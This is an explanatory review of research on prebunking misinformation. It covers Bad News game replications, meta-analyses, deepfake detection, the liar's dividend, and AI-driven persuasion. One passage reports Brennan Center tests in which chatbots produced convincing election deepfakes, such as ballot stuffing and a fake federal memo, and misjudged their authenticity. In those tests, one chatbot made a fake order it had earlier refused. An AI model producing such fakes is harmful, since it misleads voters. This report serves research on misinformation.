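*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four attempts to replicate the trial from *Good News about Bad News* with new participants, each run by a team of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada. The 353 participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and then rated the same tweets again. All four teams found that the game reduced belief in the false tweets, as in the original trial. But it also reduced belief in the true ones. Across the teams, belief fell by 0.58 standard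 deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true tweets. The AUC, which measures how well participants distinguished true tweets from false ones, did not change.

In this study, ratings fell more for tweets that people had at first thought true than for tweets they were unsure about, even when the tweets were true. Ratings that start high also have further to fall, however. Three-quarters of the tweets were false, so participants may have noticed that "false" was usually the right answer. Graham and colleagues cite earlier work in which *Bad News* raised ratings of true items when there were equal numbers of true and false items.

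Graham and colleagues calculated that even if the game had lowered belief only in false tweets, their study would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting that it affected true and false tweets differently. The evidence that the game made people doubt true tweets is therefore stronger than the evidence that it taught them nothing. Graham and colleagues also doubt that the players' new scepticism would have lasted until the next day.

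### A replication from India

In 2023, Iyengar, Gupta and Priya reported a result that stood out in favour of *Bad News*. The 1,002 adults they recruited through Indian universities became clearly better at telling true Indian headlines from false ones after playing the game, and the improvement remained in a signal detection analysis (d = 0.45). But every participant rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. If the second set was easier, participants would have seemed to improve even if they had learned nothing.

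Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment with 150 people of Indian nationality, using the same headlines but showing half of the participants the two sets in reverse order. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias didn't change significantly either. This study is evidence that the game doesn't help much, but not that it does harm.

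It also doesn't fully explain the earlier result. If an easier second set had caused the improvement, the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved too, but they did not. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps the participants, the age of the headlines by then, or chance in a test with only two true items at each stage. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but not one of 0.1, which some defenders of prebunking would consider worth having.

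Seabrooke and colleagues are a little harsh elsewhere in judging which effects are too small to matter. They dismiss a study of 516 Swedish school students because its effect on discernment was only 0.06 standard deviations, but they also report that the students' AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. In the 2019 data, a smaller rise from 0.88 to 0.91 corresponded to an effect of 0.17, so the 0.06 figure is probably too low or on a different scale.

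### The developers' reply

The group behind the games responded by running many more experiments. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to call everything false. They concluded that practitioners can use prebunking widely "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust".

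The authors include Sander van der Linden, who helped to create *Bad News*, and Stephan Lewandowsky, a co-author of the YouTube study. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an outside account of the dispute, Stafford praises the open data, open code and preregistration but points out that all 33 experiments came from the group's own research. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake headlines that look more obviously fake than real ones do, adding more of them doesn't help. Stafford moved towards thinking that inoculation works, though with some doubt remaining, and this view seems about right.

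Critics and defenders were also not always judging the same thing. Many of the video experiments test whether people can distinguish manipulative items from neutral versions of the same story, and either version can be true or false. People can get better at spotting fearmongering without getting better at spotting lies. Gordon Pennycook, Adam Berinsky and colleagues tested this in 2024, in five studies with more than 7,000 people and headlines based on real true and false stories. Inoculating people against emotional manipulation helped them recognise it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. If this is typical, both sides may be right about their own data, but this kind of prebunking would not teach voters to tell true from false, which is the skill they need.

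Other results from the developers are mixed. In the before-and-after data from *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022), *Bad News* lowered trust in false posts (d = −0.37) more than in real news (d = −0.10), which looks like better discernment. But Seabrooke and colleagues list signal detection results for the same paper that show gains in discernment of only 0.02 to 0.13 standard deviations. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, a team that included the game's developers expected *Bad News* to reduce both excessive distrust and naivety. Seabrooke and colleagues count this experiment among those in which players became more suspicious but no better at telling true items from false ones. The researchers' loyalties therefore can't explain the whole disagreement.

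A newer game, *Bad Vaxx*, did better. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three randomised trials with 2,326 people, in which players became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content. The version in which players fight misinformation worked better than the one in which they spread it, as *Bad News* players do.

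### Other attempts to pool the evidence

Another team pooled data from individual participants and reached the opposite conclusion to Simchon's. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people and compares inoculation with other methods, including media literacy lessons, accuracy prompts and payment for correct answers. On average, inoculation had essentially no effect on discernment (a change in d' of 0.002) but made people somewhat more likely to answer "false" (a change of 0.104 in the criterion, using the paper's scoring).

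In the invented example above, a shift of 0.104 would mean people call about four more of every 100 items false, whether the items are true or fake. This effect is modest, but it would still do more harm than good if nearly all messages were genuine.

The estimate for inoculation is much weaker than the total of 30,530 suggests, because only 729 people in the main analysis had received an inoculation. The margin of error for d' runs from −0.127 to 0.144. The upper end would mean catching nearly three more fakes in every 100 and wrongly doubting two or three fewer true items. The researchers dropped answers at the midpoint of a scale to fit different rating scales into one method, and 28% of participants were left out of the analysis overall.

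Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled published results, not raw data, from 42 studies with 42,530 participants. They found that inoculation improved discernment by 0.20 standard deviations, but only 12 of the studies measured discernment of credibility, and 35 tested people immediately afterwards. The studies tested texts and videos as well as games. Seabrooke and colleagues add that for the studies that both Lu's team and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analysed, Lu's figures also mostly show people trusting real news less.

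*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* is the largest of these reviews, with 40 studies and 85,373 participants, but the least useful here. Its two outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how willing they are to share it, and neither can show whether prebunking makes people better at recognizing misleading content or just more suspicious in general.

| Analysis | Evidence | Discernment | Response bias |
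|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games, mostly with few true items | No better with comparable items | More inclined to say "false" |
| Graham and colleagues | 353 new participants, one game | No better | More inclined to say "false" |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 new participants, one game | No better | No clear change |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments by the developers' group, games and videos | Better | No change |
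| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* | 30 experiments, with 729 inoculated people in the main analysis | No better, but imprecise | More inclined to say "false" |
| Lu and colleagues | 42 published studies, 12 of them on credibility discernment | Better (d = 0.20) | Not separated |

In June 2025, two independent researchers, Pfänder and Altay (2025), presented plans in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* to pool raw data on many kinds of intervention and analyse all of it using signal detection. They had processed 13 experiments, none of them on the games, and said it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true information from false or only make them more sceptical.

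We think the original *Bad News* game makes people more suspicious but improves their judgment of truth little, if at all, though this is disputed. The evidence of better discernment is stronger for videos and newer games, but most of it comes from their developers, and much of it is about recognizing manipulation rather than falsehood.

### Which prebunks are most likely to breed doubt

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why *Bad News* might fail to improve discernment. First, players learn a lot about what fake news looks like but very little about what true news looks like. Second, reputable newspapers also use some of the tricks the game teaches, such as polarising language, which fits the Boston Review essay's objection to technique prebunks. Third, people seem to judge headlines mostly by intuition, so explicit rules may not help them much. The first two reasons apply to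 any technique prebunk, including a video.

The European election videos had this problem in a milder form, since their viewers more often saw manipulation where there was none. Biddlestone and colleagues also found in 2025 that inoculation videos could raise distrust. But the European viewers also became more willing to share ordinary items, which people who had become suspicious of everything wouldn't do. People may call a post manipulative in a quiz without disbelieving it.

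General warnings carry the same risk and bring less benefit. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true as well as false headlines. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues reported experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Stafford presents this study as independent evidence against inoculation, which goes a little too far, because Hoes's team did not test inoculation games or videos. The study is better evidence about the warnings and tips that election offices often use in place of a full prebunk.

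Claim-specific prebunks seem safer, since the Brazilian readers in Carey's study did not come to doubt true statements about the voting system. This is plausible because voters who learn how officials test voting machines can compare the next claim with that fact, whereas a general warning that people lie only gives them a reason for doubt.

Research on climate disinformation offers similar evidence. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested whether its inoculations had only made people say "false" more often. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action (d = 0.11). Their judgments of true statements did not change meaningfully, whichever side the statements supported. The analysis was exploratory and the gain was small, but the result shows that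 an inoculation can work without making people doubt true statements.

None of these experiments showed people a genuine polling-place message after warning them about fake ones. A voter who remembers all of Alder County's prebunk should trust a posted letter more, but one who remembers only "someone may send you a false message about where to vote" might throw the letter away. People forget many details of a prebunk within weeks, so the second kind of voter may become more common as election day approaches.

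### What reduces the harm

Practice with feedback is the best-tested remedy. Leder and colleagues (2024) had people judge news items after playing a game and then told them how they had done. Players who got this feedback became better at telling real news from misinformation than players who did not, mainly because they got better at recognising real news. This fits the idea that the original game teaches people to spot misinformation but not to recognise real news.

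The gains were small, though. Seabrooke and colleagues list the changes in three of these experiments with *Bad News*. In the largest, with 2,558 people, discernment rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and fell by 0.05 without it. The shift towards "false" was 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without it. In another, with 882 people, discernment rose by 0.19 and people became slightly less suspicious. In the third, with 419 people, nothing changed significantly. Feedback therefore seems to remove much of the harm but add only a little skill. Like a practice test, it is also hard to deliver through an advertisement.

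Accuracy prompts, which ask people to think about whether something is true, may help when combined with a prebunk. When Pennycook's team paired the inoculation with such a prompt, people got better at telling true headlines from false ones because they believed more of the true ones. Neither part worked alone. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* likewise found no clear effect for accuracy prompts by themselves. A prompt is only one sentence, so a campaign could easily add it, but Pennycook's headlines were not about voting, and the same sentence may not work on a fake election notice.

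Payment was the only method in that pooled analysis that clearly improved discernment without increasing suspicion (a gain of 0.199 in d'). In the South African fact-checking experiment, too, only paid participants improved. Election offices can't pay voters to think carefully, but the result suggests that people often have more skill than they use and sometimes miss fakes because they don't make enough effort.

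### Does repeating the falsehood spread it?

A prebunk has to mention the rumour it refutes, and people tend to believe statements they have heard before. If this effect were large, prebunked people would sometimes believe the rumour more than people who had read nothing. The risk should grow after a few weeks, when people might remember the rumour but forget the refutation.

Neither Linegar's nor Carey's follow-up surveys found such a reversal. But the rumours in those experiments had circulated for years, so the prebunks introduced them to few people. Prebunking a little-known rumour would be a harder test, because it would introduce the rumour to most of its audience.

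The replication by Fransen and colleagues comes closer to that test because it dealt with beliefs that people rarely hear disputed. Going by the published figures, reading a refuted objection lowered students' belief by roughly 0.2 points on the 15-point scale before any attack, and prevented a loss of about 0.8 points when the attack followed. On those numbers, the prebunk helps on average only if more than about a quarter of students later encounter the attack.

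This is a rough calculation from small differences, and a 0.2-point drop in certainty about a health truism may have no practical consequences. But it suggests that repetition is most likely to do net harm when an office warns everyone about a falsehood that very few people would have seen.

### Does it provoke resistance?

People who feel that someone is telling them what to think may hold their existing views more firmly. Roozenbeek and colleagues chose funny, nonpolitical examples for their YouTube videos so that viewers would not become defensive.

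In the experiments on elections, resistance made some messages less effective but didn't make them backfire. Republicans who saw Carey's prebunk believed fewer false statements than those who saw the placebo, even when the prebunk included the forewarning that seemed to put them off. But Carey's participants had no easy way to avoid the message.

Outside a survey, people can ignore a message they dislike, as some of those who abandoned Linegar's prebunking chatbot may have done. A prebunk that annoys its intended audience is therefore more likely to be ignored than to make them believe the rumour.

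## Does prebunking help against deepfakes and cloned voices?

A short lesson can make people better at spotting AI-made images, but general warnings that deepfakes exist mostly make people doubt real videos too. A prebunk that describes the particular fake to expect should keep working as AI improves, although the best-known evidence for this approach is a wartime example, not an experiment. Spotting the fake is also not enough, because a deepfake can change what people think of someone even when they know it is fake.

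### What voters have seen and heard

An early case came two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. A recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The recording was hard to answer because it appeared during the 48-hour silence that Slovakia imposes on campaigns and the media before a vote.

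Šimečka's party finished second in Slovakia's election, and some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung it. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) dispute this in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, pointing to the country's low trust in institutions and long exposure to disinformation. Nobody can measure how much one recording changed a national result. For prebunking, it matters more that the recording used new technology to make a familiar claim. Accusations of vote-rigging are predictable in the last days before a vote, so officials could have warned people about them without knowing whose voice would be used.

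American voters in the 2026 midterms encountered AI largely in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. In May 2026, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* counted 33 such ads. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September, on which campaigns had spent just under $80 million. By 11 October, there were 220 ads and spending had passed $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). A week after the election, Deck (2026) put total spending at $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

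Not all of these ads were deepfakes. Wesleyan counts any ad generated or enhanced with AI, including some that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. The counts also cover only paid ads, so they would miss an anonymous recording like the Slovak one.

The ads also varied in how likely they were to deceive anyone, and labels are a poor guide to that. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a parody that showed Donald Trump as a baby, which YouTube had marked as altered or synthetic, though few viewers were likely to need the label. Senator John Cornyn's AI video of a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" was also satire but carried no disclosure. An ad against New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, came closer to real deception by showing her walking beside New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and reminding him, "don't say affordable". The scene and the remark were invented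 and the ad had no disclaimer, according to Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*.

An obviously fake ad can still mislead viewers about a candidate's views. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon. Few viewers would mistake that for real footage. But the AI Talarico also gave an invented speech about God and gender, and viewers who knew the scene was fake could still believe that the real Talarico held those views. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, describes the same pattern in a conservative group's ads, which skewed Talarico's words and positions.

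In May, 48% of the ads Wesleyan had found carried an AI disclaimer, but by October fewer than 30% did. The true share was probably lower still, since Wesleyan finds some of these ads by searching for disclaimers. Disclaimers became rarer even though more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June, most often requiring a disclaimer, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Goldin (2026) also reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that state laws had not solved the problem. Voters therefore can't assume that an unlabeled video is real.

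*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), published by NPR in late November, reported that Republican-affiliated groups had run 90% of the ads and their party lost heavily. Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. But a defeat is weak evidence that the losing side's ads had no effect, because Talarico might have won by more without them. Measuring the effect would take a comparison of similar voters who did and did not see the ads. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which summarises a meeting of researchers and policy experts held days before the vote, still describes the technology's effectiveness in elections as an open question.

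An election office that warned voters about AI in campaign ads in 2026 would mostly have been warning them about one party's ads. This is a problem because Carey's experiments suggest that Republicans respond worse to a prebunk that seems to accuse their side.

### How well people and chatbots detect fakes

People do little better than guessing at spotting deepfakes. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, who were right 55.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy was about 57% for video, 53% for images and 62% for audio, but the margins of error are too wide to show which kind is easiest to spot.

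More recent tests give similar figures. In an online quiz run by Roca and colleagues (2025), researchers at Microsoft, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, and 62% were correct. People did better with portraits than with landscapes and street scenes. This is a problem for spotting fabricated evidence of fraud, which can be a picture of a drop box with no famous person in it.

Cloned voices fool people more easily. Barrington, Cooper and Farid report in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025) that listeners took a cloned voice to belong to the real person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. A phone call also has no picture to check, which made the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire in 2024 easy to produce.

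Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, asked 154 participants to judge news texts written by people and by language models. Across 918 judgements, the participants could not reliably tell the two apart, even though most of the models were old and some were small. People who knew more about fake news did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.35), so Loth and colleagues suggest that practice with AI text could serve as a prebunk. The evidence for this is weak, since they did not assign anyone to practise, and people who follow the subject may read more carefully.

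Laboratory figures could overstate how well people spot fakes in real life, where nobody prompts them to look. The figures could also understate it, because a voter can read the replies, wait a day or see whether any news outlet has picked up the story.

A voter might also ask a chatbot whether an image is real. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested this between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), an account by one of its researchers, reports that every AI tool the team tried produced convincing fakes. These included an image of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots got it wrong,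 even about images they had generated themselves.

They still failed in a follow-up test after California's AI Transparency Act took effect, although the law requires companies to supply data on where their images come from and to offer free detection tools. By October, some other safeguards had weakened and others had strengthened. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had switched to cartoons when asked for scenes of election fraud.

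The chatbots did much better with claims than with pictures. None of the six that the Brennan Center tested endorsed falsehoods about rigged machines and mass fraud, even when the researchers pressed them. They did make small mistakes, such as Claude's claim that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A voter who receives the fake memo would do better to ask a chatbot whether the government has found millions of ineligible voters than to ask whether the memo is real. Checking the claim is less useful for a secret recording of a candidate, because there may be no other evidence about the conversation.

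### What warnings and training do

The best-known tests of warning voters about deepfakes are two online survey experiments with political videos, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022). Information about deepfakes did not make people better at picking out the manipulated videos, but it did make them more likely to think that any video they watched was fake, including real ones.

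This shifts response bias without improving discernment, which does more harm than good when most of what people see is genuine, as was surely true of political videos even in 2026.

Trying harder doesn't seem to help people detect deepfakes either. Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled Twice*, found that neither raising awareness of deepfakes nor paying for correct answers made their 210 participants more accurate. The participants also overestimated their ability. Payment does seem to improve people's judgement of news, so they may have less unused skill in judging footage for a warning to bring into use.

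Training is more promising. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of five short lessons:

- a text describing errors that are common in AI-made images
- the same text with example images
- a game about finding the errors
- practice at telling real images from fake ones, with feedback
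- an explanation of how AI generates images

Participants then judged 15 images as real or fake. The lessons improved their detection of deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images. This is the best evidence that a lesson about deepfakes can avoid making people more suspicious of real images. Geissler and colleagues describe earlier lessons whose tips for spotting AI-made images helped people recognize fakes but also led them to reject more real images.

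The result may have been better because most of these lessons gave people something concrete to check or let them practise on real images as well as fake ones. This would fit the finding that feedback reduces the suspicion *Bad News* creates.

The 13-point figure needs some caution because it is the best result among five lessons, and the best of several results tends to be partly luck. Participants also knew they were judging whether images were real, and the experiment did not cover video or sound. An election office that ran the same lesson as an advertisement would reach fewer people, for less time, and should expect a much smaller effect.

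Geissler and colleagues point out that most inoculation research doesn't deal with detecting fake media. Participants learn about misinformation tactics, but someone who knows that opponents may invent a scandal still can't tell whether a particular video is fake. A few experiments they cite come closer. In one, cues on short videos helped adolescents notice misinformation tactics on TikTok. In another, explaining how an image was manipulated made people believe its message less.

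### Knowing that it is fake is not enough

Even a perfect detector would not solve the problem that Paxton's ad raises. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with several hundred people in total. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. The video influenced judgements of the person even among those who believed the warning. This resembles the continued influence effect of ordinary false claims.

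The videos were not about politics, and the participants had no earlier opinion of the people in them. Voters usually know something about a candidate, which could weaken the effect, or strengthen it if the fake matches what they already suspect. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, made a similar point to Rogelberg about the midterms: voters may recognise an ad as AI and still absorb its misinformation.

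The warnings in these experiments were closer to labels than to full prebunks, since they told people that the video was false without telling them what really happened. Corrections generally work better when they include both. A fuller prebunk against Paxton's ad would have told voters what Talarico had actually said about God and gender, to replace the invented speech. Campaigns and journalists would have to do this, because an election office can't explain a candidate's views without seeming to take sides.

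### Three lessons a prebunk could teach

A prebunk against deepfakes can tell people to look for visual flaws, check the source, or expect a specific fake. The examples below are invented.

| Lesson | What voters might read | What better AI does to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws | "Check the hands, the shadows and the lettering." | Makes it steadily less useful | Real footage has odd details too |
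| Check the source | "Who published this first? Has any outlet you know confirmed it?" | Very little | Takes time, and some sources lie openly |
| Expect this fake | "In the last days before the vote, you may hear a fake recording of an official admitting fraud." | Almost nothing | Covers only fakes that someone can predict |

Teaching people to look for flaws has the best experimental support of these lessons, since it produced most of Geissler's 13-point effect, but AI is making it obsolete. Groh and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 2,215 people tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. People did better with sound and pictures than with a transcript alone, so they were relying more on how a politician spoke than on what the politician said. Better generators remove the audio and visual cues they relied on. In the same experiments, the best AI voices of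 the time were harder to detect than a human impersonator.

AI-generated fakes still had flaws in October 2026, when Meta AI garbled some of the text in its fake executive order. But a forger can try again until the text is clean and publish only that version. Teaching people to look for errors could even make the clean version more convincing, because they may take the absence of errors as proof that it is real. Few people look closely anyway. In earlier research that Geissler and colleagues cite, only 2% of participants used a systematic method, such as zooming in, without being prompted.

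**Checking the source** doesn't depend on how the fake looks or sounds. It suits material about voting, where a reliable source exists and is easy to find. Ahmed recommends being sceptical of any photo or clip about voting that has no clear source, and getting information on casting a ballot from the local election office. If someone clones the voice of Alder County's clerk, a voter can call the number on their voter card without having to judge whether the voice is real.

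The lesson works less well against deepfakes of candidates. Knowing that Paxton's ad came from Paxton doesn't help a viewer identify which parts are false. A supposedly secret recording like the Slovak one has a ready explanation for lacking an official source. Established outlets can also carry fakes. Ahmed mentions an Iranian operation that tried to place nearly 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them. Most people also won't make the effort to use verification methods such as reverse image search on a clip they are about to scroll past.

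**Warning people to expect a specific fake** is a claim-specific prebunk applied to deepfakes. In the best-known example, the Ukrainian government warned at the start of March 2022, soon after the Russian invasion, that Russia might release a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. Such a video appeared about two weeks later, after hackers broke into a Ukrainian news site, and Zelensky quickly dismissed it in a video of his own. The fake seems to have fooled few people.

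This is encouraging, but the warning alone doesn't explain the result. The video was crude, Ukrainians had strong reasons to doubt that their president would surrender, and there was no comparison group that missed the warning. A better fake of a less famous person, released the night before an election, would be a much harder test.

Nobody can predict a fake candidate's exact words, but only some kinds of fake are useful to a forger. Forgers trying to affect a vote at the last minute have good reason to show a candidate withdrawing, an official admitting fraud or a poll worker destroying ballots. A prebunk can answer each of these with facts that are true no matter who appears in the clip. The facts about election procedures that Linegar's and Carey's teams tested are the obvious ones to use, though neither team tested them against video that looks real.

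This lesson also has a drawback that the other two mostly avoid. A warning to expect a fake recording of an official admitting fraud would help an official who really had admitted it to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that AI can fake a recording, someone caught on a real recording can call it fake and hope that enough people believe the denial. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend.

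Some politicians have dismissed apparently real recordings and images as fake. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said two damaging audio clips of him were fabricated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged the second clip authentic but could not determine whether the first was. In 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Reporters could easily refute this because thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

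These cases show that politicians use the excuse, but not that it works. Thiaga Rajan lost the finance ministry within weeks. The best evidence on whether voters believe such denials comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses, some of which falsely called the story misinformation. When participants read about the scandal, the false denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. When they saw video of it, the denial mostly failed.

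In those experiments, the liar's dividend was real for written reports but small or absent for video, where people usually worry about it most. It may be larger for video now, because the experiments predate widely available, convincing AI video. Video persuades partly because people assume it is hard to fake, and that assumption was much weaker by 2026, after a campaign full of AI ads. The experiments also didn't test audio, which is probably easier to deny than video, since people know less about what a genuine recording should sound like.

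Prebunking could add to the liar's dividend if it makes people doubt real footage, as the warnings tested by Ternovski and colleagues did. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, recommends care with prebunks that show people AI-made content to build their detection skills, because they could increase scepticism. Ridout worries about voters who conclude "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop believing anything. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) found some evidence for this in an experiment with 2,005 people in Britain. A deepfake of Barack Obama left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

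None of these experiments tested the full sequence, in which a prebunk leads people to disbelieve a real recording and their disbelief benefits the politician in it. Only some people would be affected at each step, so the total effect may be small. But real recordings of wrongdoing are rare and can matter a great deal, and even a modest rise in disbelief could decide whether a politician is held accountable.

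A prebunk that warns only that videos can be fake gives liars an excuse to dismiss real footage. The risk is probably lower if it also describes what usually accompanies genuine footage, such as a second camera angle, a named witness or the full unedited recording, because voters can then use these signs to reject false denials as well as deepfakes.

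## Does it hold against personalised, high-volume AI content?

Nobody seems to have tested a full prebunk against a chatbot that argues with voters about how an election is run, a message built around a voter's personal details, or a falsehood repeated by hundreds of AI-run accounts. The nearest tests had mixed results. Telling people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them cut its influence by a quarter to a half. Pop-up warnings about personally targeted advertisements had no effect. A lesson on persuasion strategies made no clear difference to how well people judged AI-written false claims, except on unfamiliar topics.

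Personalisation, conversation and volume each make prebunking harder. Officials may never see a message that goes to one voter, so they can't answer it in advance. A chatbot can respond to whatever a voter learned from a prebunk. And seeing the same falsehood many times gives a voter more chances to start believing it.

Most experiments on AI persuasion use policy questions on which people can reasonably disagree, such as whether to build denser housing. They measure how much AI can change people's opinions, not how well it can deceive them. Only a few experiments have tested false claims.

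### Personal data adds little to persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on the subject in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which in most cases argued for a position the researchers had chosen. The average persuasive conversation moved people about 9 points towards that position on a 100-point scale. Giving a model personal information, such as the person's age, party or own explanation of their view, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

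Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so an attacker with bad data might do better with generic messages.

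The best-known figure for a large personalisation effect comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues, whose participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the opponent's odds of changing their mind were about 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Because the comparison was with human debaters, this figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of using GPT-4, although *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the advantage of a persuader with personal data over one without. Without the data, GPT-4 still did better than people, but by much less. Salvi's experiment therefore suggests a larger role for personal data than Hackenburg's does, but Hackenburg's is far bigger and compares AI with AI.

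Small effects can matter in a close election. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* estimates that matching advertisements to people's personalities would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 who saw them. The estimate comes from a simulation based on people's ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, not on actual votes.

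Warning people that political advertisements were tailored to them did not make the advertisements less persuasive in three experiments with 1,767 people, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw real political advertisements from Facebook, some of which matched their score on openness to experience, a personality trait. Before half of the matched advertisements, a pop-up warned that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them. People rated matched advertisements as more persuasive with or without the pop-up, and each experiment was large enough to detect even a 5% reduction.

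The pop-up had no refutation, so this is weak evidence about a full prebunk. It told people that an advertisement suited them, which gave them little reason to disbelieve it. An earlier study, *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, had more success by first telling people about their own personality, which made them better at spotting advertisements aimed at them. But as Carrella and colleagues note, it did not measure whether the advertisements persuaded them any less.

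None of these experiments covers the use of personal data that should worry an election office most, which is making a fake message look official. A text that includes a voter's name and current polling place is believable because those details are right. In the persuasion experiments, personal data was meant to make an argument more appealing. A prebunk that taught Alder County's voters to distrust vague greetings would fail against such a text, but one that told them "We never announce a move by text" would still be true however much the sender knew.

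### A chatbot that argues back

Conversation seems to add much more to persuasion than personal data does. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. After a month, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction, so the size of this advantage isn't settled. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI was also more persuasive than expert humans when people didn't know which they were talking to.

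Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that promoted candidates during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots seemed to work best on people who opposed the candidate, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. About a third of the shift in opinion remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, so awareness alone doesn't fully protect people.

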